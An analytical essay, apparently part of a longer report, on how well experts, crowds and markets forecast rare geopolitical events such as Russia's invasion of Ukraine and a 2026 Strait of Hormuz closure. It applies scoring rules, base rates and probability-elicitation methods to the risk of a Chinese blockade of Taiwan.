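American international relations scholars predicted Russia's use of force in Ukraine fairly well. In *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) asked them between 16 December and 31 January whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or in new parts of Ukraine within a year. Of the 378 who answered, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. Among specialists on the region, 36 of 60 said yes, according to *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The post criticises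 these forecasts, noting that a limited police action would also have counted and that the specialists did worse than anyone who had read and believed the *Washington Post*.

The American public had a similar view. *Daily Survey* (2022) polled 1,000 adults in late January, and 62% thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine within two years was very or fairly likely. Scholars had done worse in 2014. In a poll that closed the day before Russian forces took Sevastopol airport, only 14% of 905 scholars expected Russia to intervene, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

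Hendrix and colleagues asked the other half of their respondents about China. Only 11% expected it to use force against Taiwan within a year, 69% did not, and no attack came. So the scholars distinguished the crisis that led to war from the one that did not, an ability measured by resolution. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.3 about Russia and 6.9 about China.

### Reasoning from the costs

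Many prominent experts nevertheless predicted that Russia would not invade. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviewed forecasts by scholars, think-tank analysts and regional experts from late 2021 until the invasion, and found that most of the sceptics thought invading would do Russia and Vladimir Putin too much harm. They expected a long and bloody occupation and sanctions that would damage the economy, both of which would weaken Putin's hold on power. They argued that Putin was well placed to know this and would therefore hold back.

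The experts were right about how much an invasion would harm Russia, and the Kremlin had access to the evidence. Driedger and Polianskii identify two things the experts missed. Russia's leaders had taken larger risks with each operation since the war in Georgia. They also misjudged those risks, partly because officials told their superiors what they wanted to hear. For example, Moscow left large reserves in Western institutions, where governments froze them as soon as the war began.

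This does not mean that analysts should ignore costs. They need to estimate what the leader believes about the costs, and how much risk the leader will accept, instead of assuming that the leader agrees with them. If c is the chance that the leader sees the costs as the analyst does, then

P(attack) = c × P(attack if the leader agrees) + (1 − c) × P(attack if the leader does not)

Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% if the leader agrees and 50% if not, and c, the chance that the leader agrees, is 80%. The overall chance of an attack is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. An analyst who assumes the leader agrees sets c to 100% and gets 2%.

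Two individual forecasts fit this explanation. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia would struggle to conquer Ukraine, but concluded that Putin would not try because he "is not a fool". Hanania correctly predicted the invasion, partly because he shared the Kremlin's mistaken belief that Ukrainian resistance would collapse quickly. He later suggested that Putin might have reasoned the same way.

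According to Driedger and Polianskii, the better forecasts considered several causes and stated their assumptions. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, thought war might not come if Putin "understands all this, as one hopes he does". But Driedger and Polianskii selected prominent forecasts rather than a systematic sample, and they knew the outcome, which matters because a leader's misjudgement is much easier to recognise after an offensive has failed. They admit that they had also thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, for the same reasons as others did.

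### The same argument about China

Some forecasts about Taiwan use the same kind of argument, though Driedger and Polianskii do not discuss China. Michael DeSombre, the American diplomat who thinks markets exaggerate the danger, cites strong deterrence and Xi Jinping's rationality. The Stimson Center relies partly on terrain that would make a quick victory difficult. UnHerd's superforecasters lowered their estimates because losing a war would endanger any Chinese leader. All three arguments depend on Xi seeing the costs roughly as the forecasters do.

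Most of the forecasts that von Sydow reviewed paid little attention to China's reasons for restraint. Many of those forecasters are more likely to overlook the costs that might deter China than to overestimate their deterrent effect.

There is also less evidence that China's leaders accept large risks. Russia had attacked two neighbours before 2022, whereas China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. A misjudgement is harder to rule out. The purge of China's military leadership has delayed preparations for war, but it may also have removed officers who would have told Xi that a plan would fail. The earlier worked example treated the purge as evidence against a blockade, with a likelihood ratio of 0.67. If these two effects cancel out, the ratio is 1 and the example's five-year estimate rises from 12% to 17%.

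The argument that China will be deterred by the harm it would suffer also applies much less to a quarantine, which it could begin with coast guard ships and call off within days. A forecaster who is confident that this harm will deter an invasion can therefore infer little about the chance of a quarantine.

### The Strait of Hormuz: forecasts before the strikes

Nine days before the strikes, the bank MUFG (2026) noted that Iran had never closed the strait. The 47 years without a closure, from the 1979 revolution to the end of 2025, give an annual probability of closure of 1.1% by the Jeffreys formula and 2.0% by Laplace's rule.

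The Metaculus crowd's forecast in 2025 was close to this base rate. In *Will the Strait of Hormuz be closed before 2026?* (2025), which opened in July, the crowd gave a 2% chance over about half a year, equivalent to an annual hazard of about 4%. The strait stayed open until the deadline and closed two months later, so the closure did not refute the forecast.

Counting crises gives a higher figure. Iran had threatened to close the strait at least four times (2011–12, 2018, 2019 and June 2025) without doing so. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of a closure in the next crisis at 1/6, or 17%. The four Taiwan Strait crises gave the same figure for a blockade of the main island.

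Other sources reached similar numbers in early 2026. On 2 January, Good Judgment Open opened a question, *In 2026, will tanker ship daily transit calls* (2026), on whether the strait's daily count would fall below 15 on two consecutive days. The lowest daily count on record at the time was 26. By mid-February at the latest, the crowd gave such a fall a 21% chance. Over the following month its forecast rose to 56%, but it is unclear how much of the rise came before the strikes.

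The oil price gives a second estimate. Brent crude closed at $70.94 on 27 February, after rising by about $10 since mid-December, according to S&P Global's *US and Israel strike Iran, raising oil supply security risks* (2026). Bloomberg Economics estimated that a complete closure would push it to $108. If the whole rise reflected the risk of a closure, oil would otherwise have cost about $61, and the implied probability is (71 − 61)/(108 − 61), or 21%. The true figure was probably lower, because traders also feared other losses, such as damage to Iran's oil industry.

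| Date in 2026 | Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Energy expert | US attacks Iran soon | 75% |
| Mid-February or earlier | Good Judgment Open | Tanker traffic collapses in 2026 | 21% |
| About 20 February | Good Judgment Open | Iran strikes a Gulf state by late December | 59% |
| About 21 February | Good Judgment Open | US strikes Iran by late December | 75% |
| 23 February | Polymarket | US strikes Iran by 27 February | 13% |
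| 27 February | Oxford Economics | Strait stays open without serious disruption | 45% |

*Top energy expert says probability the U.S. will attack Iran soon* (Ma, 2026) reported the first of these forecasts, and the Polymarket price comes from *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (bne IntelliNews, 2026). That contract had attracted over $372 million, and some traders may have had inside knowledge, but they did not foresee the date. On 23 February they gave an 87% chance that there would be no attack by Friday. They were right, but the attack came on Saturday.

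Oxford Economics' *Iran and the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), published the day before the strikes, gave a 45% probability to an open strait and 30% to traffic falling by half for two months. The remaining 25% covered all other outcomes, including a closure.

Forecasters expected the attack but not Iran's response. If Iran would close the strait only after an American attack, and the chance of an attack was 75% and the chance of a closure at most 25%, then the chance of a closure given an attack was at most 0.25/0.75, or 33%. Iran also exports its own oil through the strait, so reasoning from the cost of a closure again suggested the wrong outcome. Forecasts about Taiwan also require predicting how a government will respond to an event. A forecaster could correctly predict that Beijing will respond to a declaration of independence, for example, and still be wrong about whether it will respond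 with a drill or a blockade.

### How a closure counted

Sources disagree on when the strait closed. Iran declared it shut on 28 February, according to S&P Global's *Iran claims Hormuz closure as oil tanker traffic drops sharply* (2026). Tanker traffic in the main shipping lanes stopped the next day, but Thomson Reuters dates the closure to 2 March.

Polymarket's main contract was a bet on whether Iran would close the strait by 31 March. It traded at 74.5% on 4 March, according to *Prediction Market Roundup March 05, 2026* (2026), then at 82% on the evening of 5 March and 97% a day later. Under the rules quoted in Econbrowser's *Closing the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026), the strait counted as closed if Iranian actions directly caused the seven-day average of ship transits to fall by at least 80% from its level 30 days earlier, or if there was a consensus of credible reports that Iran had halted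 traffic.

On the evening of 5 March, the strait only had to stay closed for a few more days, so the 82% was hardly a forecast of Iran's decision. According to World Monitor, which analyses ship counts from the International Monetary Fund's PortWatch service, traffic averaged about 90 ships a day in February and 4.8 in March. At the March rate, the average for 2 to 8 March would be about 95% below its level a month before. The other 18% reflected doubts about whether the strait would stay closed and how the contract would settle.

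Most of the money also came late. The contract for a closure by 31 January, which settled as No, attracted 450 traders and $322,000 in trades, according to the data site Struct. The March contract eventually attracted 12,821 traders and $83 million, but only $11.4 million of that had been traded by 5 March.

Comparing traffic with its level 30 days earlier works well for detecting a new closure but not for measuring one already under way. The strait was effectively shut in both April and May, yet average daily transits fell only 24%, from 8.5 to 6.5. A contract on a closure in May that used only the ship counts would probably have settled as No. A similar rule for Taiwan's ports or chip exports would work better with a fixed period before the crisis as its baseline.

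Even a fixed baseline can be disputed. Reuters (2026) gives normal traffic as about 125 ships a day, while PortWatch's average for 2025 was 91.5. At 20 ships a day, traffic would be down 84% from the Reuters figure and 78% from PortWatch's, so it would meet a threshold of an 80% drop only on the Reuters baseline. Daily counts also differ. S&P Global counted 14 ships on 20 April, while Reuters' *Shipping Traffic Through Hormuz Still Largely Halted* (2026) reported three in the 24 hours up to the next day. Ships that switch off their transponders may be missing from both counts.

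The drop in traffic became harder to explain in April, when American forces were blockading Iran's ports while Iran restricted the strait. *Dual Hormuz Blockade Cuts Ship Transits to Near Zero* (Prem and Lee, 2026) attributes the near-absence of ships to both. High insurance premiums also kept ships away. According to S&P Global, war-risk premiums rose from 0.1–0.3% of a ship's value to 2.5–5% after attacks on vessels, or up to $7.5 million per voyage for a large tanker. High premiums could similarly keep ships away from Taiwan's ports even if China stopped none, and that might not count as a blockade under Polymarket's Taiwan rules.

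Small differences in wording can also lead to very different forecasts. In March 2022, one market gave a 52% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv, while Metaculus gave 92% on an almost identical question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) found only one difference, which was that the market required two media sources and Metaculus required one.

### Forecasts of reopening

In late March, Polymarket traders gave a 37% chance that the strait would be open by the end of April, according to Econbrowser's *Probability of 2 Qtr Negative Growth in 2026 at Post-Strike High* (2026), but it was not open by then. On 15 June, after a framework deal to end the war and reopen the strait, shippers said confidence could take weeks to return (Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues, *Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit*, 2026). Around that time, the Metaculus crowd gave a 68% chance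 that traffic would recover for at least a day by the end of August (*Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal*).

Within days Iran declared the strait closed again, and traffic fell from 26 ships on 20 June to five the next day (investingLive, 2026). The US military said commercial ships were still getting through. The ceasefire later collapsed.

Metaculus had settled its question as Yes by 11 July, even though World Monitor's analysis, which runs into July, found that the busiest day since the closure had only 51 transits, 43% below the February average. Metaculus must have used a looser standard of "normal" or different data. The Yes gave the 68% forecast a Brier score of 0.10. If the standard had been the February average, the question would have settled as No and the forecast would have scored 0.46.

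In June, the median forecast from a group of 24 Metaculus forecasters was that the strait would return to normal on 12 October. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) still described it as largely paralysed, and traders on Kalshi gave a 33% chance of reopening by the end of the year (Econbrowser (2026)). On 10 November, Britain's maritime security agency still called traffic "below normal, but not stalled" (Hilotin (2026)). Late that month, tanker traffic was rising even though attacks on ships had increased (Bloomberg (2026)).

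### Whether the closure reached chip factories

The closure could have affected chip production by disrupting supplies of LNG and helium. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported LNG, and Qatar was one of its main suppliers. Qatar also produced around 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers.

By early April, no loaded LNG carrier had left the Gulf since the start of the war, and two carrying Qatari gas had turned back, according to Al-Monitor (2026). But there appears to be no public evidence that a shortage of gas or helium reduced chip output. Stocks, other suppliers and priority for chipmakers could each have prevented a drop. The closure is therefore useful for checking forecasts of a blockade, but it is little help in estimating how much compute a blockade would remove.

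### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between a forecast passing a chosen level and the event. In the figures below, the event date is 24 February 2022 for Ukraine and 1 March 2026, when tanker traffic stopped, for Hormuz.

| Signal | Ukraine | Strait of Hormuz |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | None | None |
| Published warning of an attack | 83 days | 28 days |
| Crowd forecast above 20% | At least 74 days | About two weeks or more |
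| Crowd forecast above 50% and staying there | 12 to 22 days | Unclear |
| Market price above 50% | Under 10 days (Manifold) | No price on record from before the strikes |

The published warning for Hormuz concerned an American attack, so a reader still had to guess how Iran would respond.

Even the longest of these, 83 days, would have been too short for a buyer of AI chips to have new ones made elsewhere, because going from a new logic die to a finished chip takes 16 weeks, about a month longer. In that time, the buyer could have moved finished chips out of Taiwan and stockpiled parts.

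Some shocks come with almost no warning. According to Hanania, until a week before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 60% chance that they would do so by 2026. Spread evenly over that period, that is about 0.4% a week. The forecasters were right about the direction of the war, but the weekly risk their forecast implied was too low to give anyone a reason to leave that week.

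### Crises that came to nothing

This comparison includes Ukraine and Hormuz because those events happened, which favours forecasters who gave the highest probabilities. Suppose two out of ten crises lead to war. An alarmist who says 80% every time has a Brier score of 0.04 on those two, where lower is better, while someone who says 20% every time scores 0.64. Over all ten crises, the alarmist averages 0.52 and the other forecaster 0.16. Scores on two wars chosen afterwards therefore can't measure accuracy. The next section covers how many cases a proper test would need.

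The same crowds also raised false alarms. Some of the clearest come from the first days of the war in Ukraine, when Astral Codex Ten collected these forecasts:

| Event | Forecast in late February 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by 1 April (Metaculus) | 69%, down from as much as 90% on the first day | Did not fall |
| Three of six large cities fall by 1 June (Metaculus) | 71% | Two fell |
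| Zelensky is no longer president on 22 April (Polymarket) | 58% | Still president |
| Russia invades another country in 2022 (Metaculus) | 12% | Did not happen |

The first three were serious misses, but they were not independent, because all of them depended on how well Ukraine would resist. The Metaculus crowd quickly lowered its forecast for the fall of Kyiv, to 14% by 14 March and 2% a week later, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). The 12% forecast was not necessarily wrong.

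Judging forecasters only on 2026 would leave out a success from the year before, when they correctly expected shipping through the Strait of Hormuz to continue during the war between Israel and Iran. In June 2025, Metaculus asked *What will be the lowest number of oil tankers* to pass through the strait on any day until September. The crowd estimated 26, and the answer was 27.

Some false alarms may also have been good forecasts. If publishing a high probability of an attack persuades a government to call it off, the forecaster will score badly even though the forecast was useful. American officials publicised Russia's plans in 2021 partly to try to prevent the war. Nobody can know how often such warnings work, but a fair record can at least include every crisis. Researchers would have to list the crises before knowing how they ended, for example by taking every question about a military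 attack that a forecasting site opened in a given year.

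## What track records show about rare events and long horizons

Even a complete list of crises would have to be very long to show who forecasts rare events well. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and a forecaster says 2%. On average, the error worsens their Brier score by (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009. The gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters in the ACE tournaments (0.189 against 0.093) was about a hundred times as large. Yet the error matters for planning, because a 2% annual risk implies a blockade every 50 years on average, and a 5% risk implies one every 20.

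### How many questions it takes

The log score shows how fast evidence builds up. When two people forecast the same event, the difference between their log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts. Over independent questions the differences add up, and a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, means that the record favours one forecaster by 20 to 1. If the true probability is 5%, a forecast of 5% gains on a forecast of 2% by an average of

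0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98) = 0.0163

per question. Reaching 20 to 1 therefore takes about 3.0/0.0163, or 184, questions.

| True probability | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected log-score gap | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.09 | 0.223 | 13 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.0064 | 0.084 | 36 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.0009 | 0.0163 | 184 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0019 | about 1,540 |

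Thirteen questions are enough to detect that a forecaster is saying 20% when the right probability is 50%. It takes more questions to detect one who says 2% instead of 5%, even though that forecast is too low by the same factor.

These numbers are averages, and luck can easily make the result misleading. If 184 events each have a 5% chance, about nine should happen. But there is an 18% chance that six or fewer happen, and the record then fits a forecast of 2% better than the correct forecast of 5%. It takes roughly 570 questions to have a 90% chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the 5% forecast.

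It would take decades to settle such a dispute by waiting to see whether Taiwan is blockaded. RAND's December 2025 forecast implied an annual hazard of 2%, while Metaculus's June 2025 forecast implied 10.7% for the years before 2030. If we treat these as constant hazards for the same event, the evidence would favour RAND by 20 to 1 only after about 32 consecutive years without a blockade. A blockade in any one year would favour Metaculus by about five to one, cancelling the evidence from 18 years without one.

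We can check forecasts about other events sooner, but they test the forecaster's general accuracy and not the Taiwan forecast itself. After several hundred questions about coups, border clashes and port closures, we might learn that when a certain crowd gives an event a 2% chance, it happens 5% of the time. To correct the crowd's Taiwan forecast accordingly, we would still have to assume that it makes the same mistake there.

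Many questions about conflict also share a cause, so together they provide less evidence than independent questions would. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, each about one region, and that when one event in a group happens, the chance of each of the others rises from 5% to about a third, which is a correlation of 0.3. The design effect, the same correction that Calleo applied to seed questions, is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 184 questions provide about as much evidence as 50 independent ones, so the test needs about 680 questions instead of 184. A quiet period can hide this problem, because hundreds of low forecasts look good if nothing happens for five years, even though the quiet may be due to a single decision in one capital.

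The Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 events a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 5% chance, and two of the events happen. The first forecaster has a slightly better average Brier score (0.0200 against 0.0205, where lower is better), because that score depends on distance in percentage points and 0.1% is closer than 5% to the actual frequency of 2%. The second has a clearly better average log score (0.110 against 0.139), because that score depends more on ratios, and 5% was too high by a factor of 2.5 while 0.1% was too low by a factor of 20. A company deciding how many chips to stockpile should care more about the ratio, because its expected loss is proportional to the probability of a blockade.

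### Forecasts made up to 25 years ahead

Hardly anyone has recorded probabilities for political events decades away and then checked them against what happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did so in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, each covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1988, 13 participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verified test. In 1997, 34 participants answered a similar list, plus 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The border questions covered China and Taiwan, among other pairs.

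The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also left out easy cases such as Iceland, which anyone can predict will not build a nuclear bomb. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Four of them in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 were experts on borders and secession.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Brier score from always forecasting that share | Non-experts | Experts |
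|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border change | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border change | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the other participants 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Both groups beat a rule that always forecast the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. This is the best evidence that political forecasts for the 2030s can contain some information.

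The evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. If each period is counted separately, the proliferation questions had ten positive outcomes, seven from the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 and three from North Korea. The experts' advantage therefore depends heavily on how well they understood three countries. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, was five to ten years away.

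Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists know more about what building a nuclear weapon requires than about why borders change. China already has the ships for a blockade, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about a political decision, as it was for many of the border questions. A blockade does resemble a nuclear weapons programme in that both require preparations that outsiders can see. Overall, the results give little reason to put extra weight on China specialists' estimates of the probability of a blockade merely because they are specialists.

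The participants underestimated border changes. Their five-year forecasts averaged about three percentage points below the actual frequency of 10%. The shortfall over 25 years was also three points. The study describes the 25-year shortfall as not significant, although its reported margin of error, one to five points, excludes zero. Here too, the outcomes were linked. Of the nine changes, three involved Ethiopia, two Serbia and two Russia, so a few regional surprises could account for the whole shortfall.

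The border questions provide another reference class for Taiwan. The researchers drew up the list before anyone knew the outcomes, so it includes disputes that stayed quiet as well as those that did not. A 10% frequency over five years implies an annual hazard of 2.1%, and 23% over 25 years implies 1.0%. Both are close to the base rates of 0.7% to 2.0% a year that the Jeffreys formula gave for a blockade of Taiwan's main island or of any island it holds. The events are different, though, because a blockade could fail without changing any border, and several of the changes on the list were secessions.

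The study can't show whether people can tell small risks apart, because participants could answer only in tenths, from 0 to 1. The organisers told them to write zero if they thought a probability was closer to 0% than to 10%, and 65% of answers were zeros. A participant who put the chance of a change between China and Taiwan at 4% over five years would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. For the log score, the researchers had to replace every zero with 1%.

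Participants also had trouble extending a risk over time. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years, and expects the hazard to stay the same, should give it 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. The participants' forecasts for later dates fitted this compounding better than simple addition, but most of those who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little. The same error could explain part of the falling hazard in Metaculus's forecasts of an invasion of Taiwan. Asking forecasters for an annual hazard as well as a probability by 2035 would show whether they really expect the danger to fade.

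In 1997, the participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts gave this a 5% chance, compared with 13% from the others. Nobody used one, so the experts had the better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average log score would have been 3.21 and the others' 2.63, where lower is better. We can't tell from one outcome which group was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for such events because it gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe.

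Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy in every period, most of all at 25 years. For the shorter periods, a more complex formula that started from the base rate and tried to add up what different forecasters knew did best. At 25 years a simple average was slightly better, perhaps because the forecasters disagreed mostly through random error.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

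A more recent test concerns threats to humanity as a whole. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about whether humanity would survive to 2100. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes how the participants did.

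Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

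The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule in effect gives every such event a probability of zero, and no forecast can score better when none of them happen. The same rule would have done equally well on Taiwan every year since 1950. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the participants' low probabilities were right.

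In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so that outcome, taken alone, favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The two groups still tied overall because these questions were only a small part of the record, but someone preparing for a crisis may care most about a forecaster's misses on unlikely events.

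The organisers had hoped to use the short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had anticipated this in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants who disagreed about the distant future had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so short-term accuracy could not distinguish between them.

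The same thing could happen with Taiwan. Two forecasters who put the annual risk of a blockade at 2% and 10% may make the same forecasts about next month's Chinese military flights and next year's defence budget. We then couldn't use their scores on those questions to judge which of them is right about a blockade.

Discussion did not resolve the disagreements either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument, with rewards for persuasive explanations, barely changed either side's forecasts. The largest change was in the estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which fell from 6% to 3% among the experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters',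 down from twelve times.

The institute then studied 22 people, some of whom gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 25% chance and others 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best question they found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one point. People who disagree about Taiwan could do the same by writing down how they would revise their forecasts after each possible result of the 2028 election. If neither side would revise much, waiting for the election will not settle their argument.

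### How people distort small probabilities

People usually ignore an unlikely event and act as if its probability were zero, but when asked to think about it, they often overestimate it (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). Asking about a blockade in a survey may therefore raise respondents' estimates.

Such estimates can be very unstable. The institute asked several hundred members of the public some of the tournament's questions, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. Researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

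Neither answer deserves much trust. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been using the form to say "very unlikely." Karger points out that the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, who might be less easily swayed. But the public's first answers were close to those of the superforecasters and experts, so a reasonable-looking number doesn't prove that the person giving it was thinking in numbers.

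The risk of a blockade is less remote. Most estimates lie between 0.3% and 12% a year, and people have more experience with probabilities in that range, for example from insurance and medical risks. A 600,000-fold error is hardly possible there, but a threefold or fivefold error is, and that would be enough to explain much of the disagreement between published forecasts.

### What rounding costs

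Some analysts respond to this uncertainty by using words or broad categories instead of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 participants in the Good Judgment Project to the middle of broader categories to measure how much accuracy was lost. With three categories, such as low, medium and high, Brier scores across all forecasters worsened by an average of 12%, and the superforecasters' scores more than tripled. With seven equal categories, the superforecasters' average loss was 40% and the median loss on a question was 10%, so a minority of questions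 accounted for most of the loss.

The results for the lowest of the seven categories, where every forecast becomes 7%, matter most for Taiwan:

| | Average change in Brier score | Median change in Brier score | Median change in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 7.5% better |
| Superforecasters | 86% worse | 32% worse | 55% worse |

Across all forecasters, replacing their small probabilities with 7% slightly improved the typical score. Many had given 0% or 1% to events that then happened, which the log score penalizes severely. The superforecasters' small probabilities were much more informative than a blanket 7%.

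The Early Warning Project estimates the risk of mass atrocities. Its *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes Jeffrey Friedman as saying that forecasters can reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance. The published table does not establish this, because superforecasters would lose accuracy from this rounding even if they could only tell near-impossible events from those with a chance of around 7%. A direct test would have to compare how often events happened after forecasts of 2% and 5%.

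People also made these forecasts only a short time ahead, on average 76 days before the question closed. A six-month question about Taiwan is not far outside that range, but a forecast for 2035 is far outside it, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot describe forecasts over several years.

Practice seems to help people use fine distinctions. Forecasters who had training, worked in teams or answered more questions gained more from precision, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. The effect of answering more questions may be partly statistical, because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that asking people for numerical estimates made them more overconfident, particularly those who were poor at estimating. But decision-makers who received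 numerical estimates became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information.

### Better ways to ask

A finer scale is the easiest remedy. If the participants of 1997 had been able to write 1% or 4%, researchers could now check whether the 4% events happened more often than the 1% events. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a method that avoids small numbers. Forecasters first estimate the chance that the event will ever happen, and then give the dates by which it would be 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened if it does. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that China will ever blockade Taiwan, and a 25% chance that such a blockade would come before 2032, implies a 10% chance of one before 2032. Both answers are in a range that people use every day. However, nobody can score the 40% because "ever" has no deadline.

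Odds such as "1 in 200" may be easier to grasp than 0.5%. Replying to the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Stan Pinsent proposed asking first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and then narrowing the range. But in three experiments on unlikely hazards, people gave very different estimates depending on whether they were asked for "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and showing them other risks for comparison did not remove the effect. Researchers could not tell how much the format affected the results of a Taiwan survey if the survey used only one.

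Comparison with a known risk can improve an individual estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez, the interviewer, to estimate the chance that an American's death would be caused by a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. The comparison helped because Rodriguez had some idea whether stings kill more people than lightning, but few people have a similar sense of whether a blockade is more likely than an earthquake.

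For Taiwan, the natural comparisons are political events with known frequencies, such as wars between divided nations or blockades by hostile governments. Those frequencies would still pull forecasters' estimates toward them. To measure this, an organiser could show half the forecasters a list of events with frequencies from 0.1% to 5% a year and the other half a list from 1% to 30%. If the two halves gave very different answers, the estimates would reflect the lists more than the forecasters' knowledge of China.

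Another approach breaks the event into steps. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) applies it to opponents' actions. For a blockade, the steps might be that a crisis begins, Beijing decides to use force, it chooses a blockade over an invasion, and it does not back down before ships stop sailing. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the four. If each is 47%, the result is about 5%.

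The steps have middling probabilities, which are easier to think about and take far fewer questions to test. As the table above shows, 13 questions can expose an error that would take 184 near the bottom of the scale. But errors in the same direction compound when the steps are multiplied. If a forecaster puts every step ten points too low, at 37%, the result is 1.9% instead of 5%, and ten points too high gives 11%. Splitting an event into different routes can instead inflate the total, as in the experiment with Olympic medals, where people gave a higher total to two categories than to one. No published test appears to have compared the two effects for rare political events.

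The Forecasting Research Institute has been running an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about small probabilities. Karger said in September 2024 that some methods were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not last. A year later, the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its coming work, and it does not appear to have published the experiment's results since.

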